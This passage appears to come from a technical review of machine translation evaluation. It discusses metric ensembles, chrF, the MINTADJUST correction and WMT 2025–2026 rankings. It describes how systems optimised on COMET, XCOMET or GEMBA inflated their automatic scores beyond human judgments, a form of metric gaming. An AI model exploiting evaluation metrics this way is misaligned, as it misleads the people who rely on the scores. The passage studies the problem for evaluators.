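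Combining several metrics clearly helps if their errors are independent, because a system that exploits one of five equally weighted metrics gets only a fifth of the benefit. Gehrmann similarly argues that training with a varied set of rewards can reduce the problems of optimising a single one. Pombal and colleagues cite Kovacs and others, who chose translations with an ensemble of metrics and got closer to human judgments than with one metric.

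Combining scores doesn't help if one output fools every metric in the combination. Mu and Lim's text of scrambled characters and broken sentences scored well on both ROUGE and BERTScore, so taking the minimum of the two would not have exposed it. The WMT result for Egyptian Arabic is a similar case from practice.

Kocmi and colleagues produced the automatic ranking for that contest with a procedure called AutoRank. For most languages, it combines three learned metrics with two language models that act as judges. AutoRank puts each metric on a common scale,

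$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{best} - \text{25th percentile}}$$

where x is a system's score and the other terms come from all systems for that language pair. It then takes the plain average of the z values. The table compares the entry Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first, with translations by GPT-4.1. Higher is better in every row.

| Scored by | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 |
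| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.8 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| People | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Both language-model judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT seventh, but its large lead on the learned metrics made up for that. GPT-4.1 was also judging its own translations, so its scores for them are somewhat suspect. If AutoRank had used each system's lowest z value instead of the average, Shy-hunyuan-MT would still have come first, with 0.38, and GPT-4.1 would have dropped to −0.14 because of its poor CometKiwi score.

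The contest organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which probably explains the very low human scores. None of the five metrics penalised this nearly as much as people did, even though the instructions to the language-model judges named the target language. A separate check for the dialect might have caught the problem, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

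Combining metrics also takes time and money, because every output has to go through several large models. If one of them is commercial, later researchers may not be able to reproduce the score.

### Held-out metrics and metric interference

Developers who optimise one metric often report another as an independent check. One common choice is chrF, the character n-gram F-score. It counts the runs of one to six characters that the candidate and reference share, averages precision P and recall R over those lengths, and combines them as

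$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

which gives recall more weight than precision. The chrF++ version adds single words and pairs of words.

chrF counts matching character sequences, so it gives partial credit for a different form of the right word. This is useful in languages whose words take many endings. "Approves" scores 0.80 against "approved", whereas BLEU counts no match. But chrF doesn't measure meaning any more than BLEU does. "Illegal" scores 0.87 against "legal" when only sequences of up to five characters, the length of the shorter word, are counted.

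Pombal and colleagues tested what a held-out metric can show when minimum Bayes risk decoding uses COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU to choose one of 20 Chinese translations. The baseline was greedy decoding, which builds a single translation by always taking the most probable next token. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Output chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
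| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by more than a point and lowered chrF and BLEU by about four. A team that checked the result with CometKiwi or MetricX would have reported an improvement, but with BLEU it would have reported a serious decline. Choosing by BLEU didn't raise BLEU, because the method has no access to the reference.

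BLEURT and COMET may not be independent. In three of the language directions tested, choosing outputs by either metric raised both scores, though in the rest it lowered the other metric's score. Learned metrics tend to share training data and design, so they can also share mistakes.

Pombal and colleagues also tried language models built for grading. When they used one of them, Prometheus 2, to choose Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and the chrF score from 49.80 to 46.99.

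A simple model shows why independence matters. Suppose that each metric's score is the text's true quality plus an error. If a system chooses its output with metric M, the change in a held-out metric H is

$$\Delta H = \Delta Q + \beta\,\Delta E_M$$

where ΔQ is the real improvement, ΔE_M is the rise in M's error, and β is how much H's error rises for each point of rise in M's. Say that M goes up by one point, of which 0.4 is quality and 0.6 is error. If the errors are independent, β is 0 and H rises by 0.4, which is correct. If β is 0.5, H rises by 0.7 and exaggerates the improvement.

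β can also be negative. If it is −1, H falls by 0.2 even though the text has improved. That may be what happens to chrF when COMET selects freer wording, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against such output. A fall in chrF is therefore a reason to ask people, and not proof that the text has become worse.

### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the inflated metric would have given a translation if it had played no part in choosing it. It takes three steps:

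1. Collect translations from one or more systems that didn't use COMET, and score each sentence with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a small statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. The team used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees.
3. For the system that did use COMET, discard its COMET scores and substitute the model's predictions.

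If COMET has risen much more than the other metrics predict, the correction removes the excess. The method needs no human ratings, but someone has to know which metric interfered, and the other metrics may be inflated too.

The 2024 WMT contest offered a good test. One entry, Tower-v2, had used COMET to choose its translations, and it came first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs but not in the human evaluation. The researchers compared it with each rival using soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this is

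$$1 - |p_h - p_m|$$

where p_h and p_m express how confident the human ratings and the metric are that one particular system is better. A metric gets 1 if it reaches the same verdict as people with the same confidence.

| Score used | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| Averaging the metrics sentence by sentence | 0.819 | 0.676 |
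| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST came first, but its gain over the uncorrected metric was much too small to count as a solution. The gain was 0.0001 against all rivals and 0.007 against the strong ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). In six of the 11 language pairs, the correction made no difference to the result against strong rivals.

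The held-out metrics did no better than COMET. Developers often switch to a different learned metric as a precaution, but that would not have helped here. The most obviously different metric, chrF, did far worse than any of the others, so an independent metric doesn't help if it is also inaccurate.

The choice of metrics mattered more than the correction. When Pombal and colleagues used only metrics that compare the output with a reference, MINTADJUST rose to 0.851, and to 0.866 when it also learned from every other system in the contest. But a plain AutoRank average of the same metrics also rose, to 0.834. The team identified these metrics as the best by looking at results on the test data, so they may do less well elsewhere.

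### What human judges changed at WMT

Shy-hunyuan-MT led AutoRank in 2025 for all the languages in the table below. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning on XCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA, a prompt that asks a language model to grade translations. AutoRank used a smaller version of xCOMET and the same kind of GEMBA prompt with different language models, so very little of the ranking came from truly held-out metrics.

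The table gives human scores out of 100. The ranking includes the human translation, and a range of places means the judges' scores didn't reliably separate the system from its neighbours.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
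| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

So the system was very good in some languages, but its quality varied more than its metric scores showed. The organisers saw similar but smaller shifts for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose their output.

The overlap metric chrF++ was an unreliable alternative. AutoRank used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that learned metrics work. For Bhojpuri, it correctly ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Shy-hunyuan-MT much lower. For Maasai, it ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but the judges gave that system 4.8 and Gemini 9.8. Translations with either score are practically unusable.

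Human judgment can correct automatic scores only for the systems that people evaluate. The organisers could afford to evaluate about 18 systems per language pair, so they picked the eight best in the restricted category for small open models and filled the remaining places by AutoRank. For Egyptian Arabic, Cohere's Command A was the last system to qualify from outside that category, and the judges then ranked it second among the machine systems. With a slightly smaller budget, it would have missed human evaluation, and its poor AutoRank score would have been its official result.

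For 2026, WMT decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. It planned for people to judge nearly every entry, and to keep this affordable, it shows them translations from weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation goes on. WMT also introduced contrastive evaluation, in which people judge several translations at once. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an entry in the accompanying metrics contest, points out that human scores from earlier years came from a different procedure, so developers couldn't know exactly what their metrics should predict.

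References have become less important at WMT. Many language pairs in 2026 had none, and the rest used machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and checked. These are cheaper than translations from scratch but almost the opposite of what Freitag and colleagues recommended. An edited machine translation is likely to keep the machine's sentence structure, which would favour systems whose output has a similar structure.

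A metric may favour edited machine translations even without references. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to grade the 2026 entries, which ranked edited machine translations well above human translations written from scratch. The paper suggests that the edited versions may be more polished, or that the model may penalise text less when it stays close to the source.

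Language models are also replacing learned metrics as judges, which brings back the problem of interference. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's paper on a translation model, cites evidence from 2025 that xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with people, and evaluates its model with GPT-5.6 Sol instead. But *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry that used votes from language models to choose between candidate translations. If the same kind of model then judges that entry, the evaluation is no longer a held-out check.

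Human evaluation is the best of these protections, and by far the slowest. The 2025 assessments took roughly 2,100 hours across the 14 language pairs for which Kocmi and colleagues report timings. Annotators who rated the same texts also didn't always agree. The correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for Chinese.

Human scores can depend heavily on the annotator, as a second rating of 40 of the Serbian documents shows. In the official evaluation, Claude 4 scored 85.9 on these documents and GemTrans, a mid-ranked entry, scored 84.2. When a researcher with translation experience rated them again, Claude 4 scored 63.2 and GemTrans 81.1. The researcher also found that some official judges had marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and had then given it a score anywhere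 from 10 to 90. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT were near the top both times, so the broad ranking was more reliable than the individual scores.
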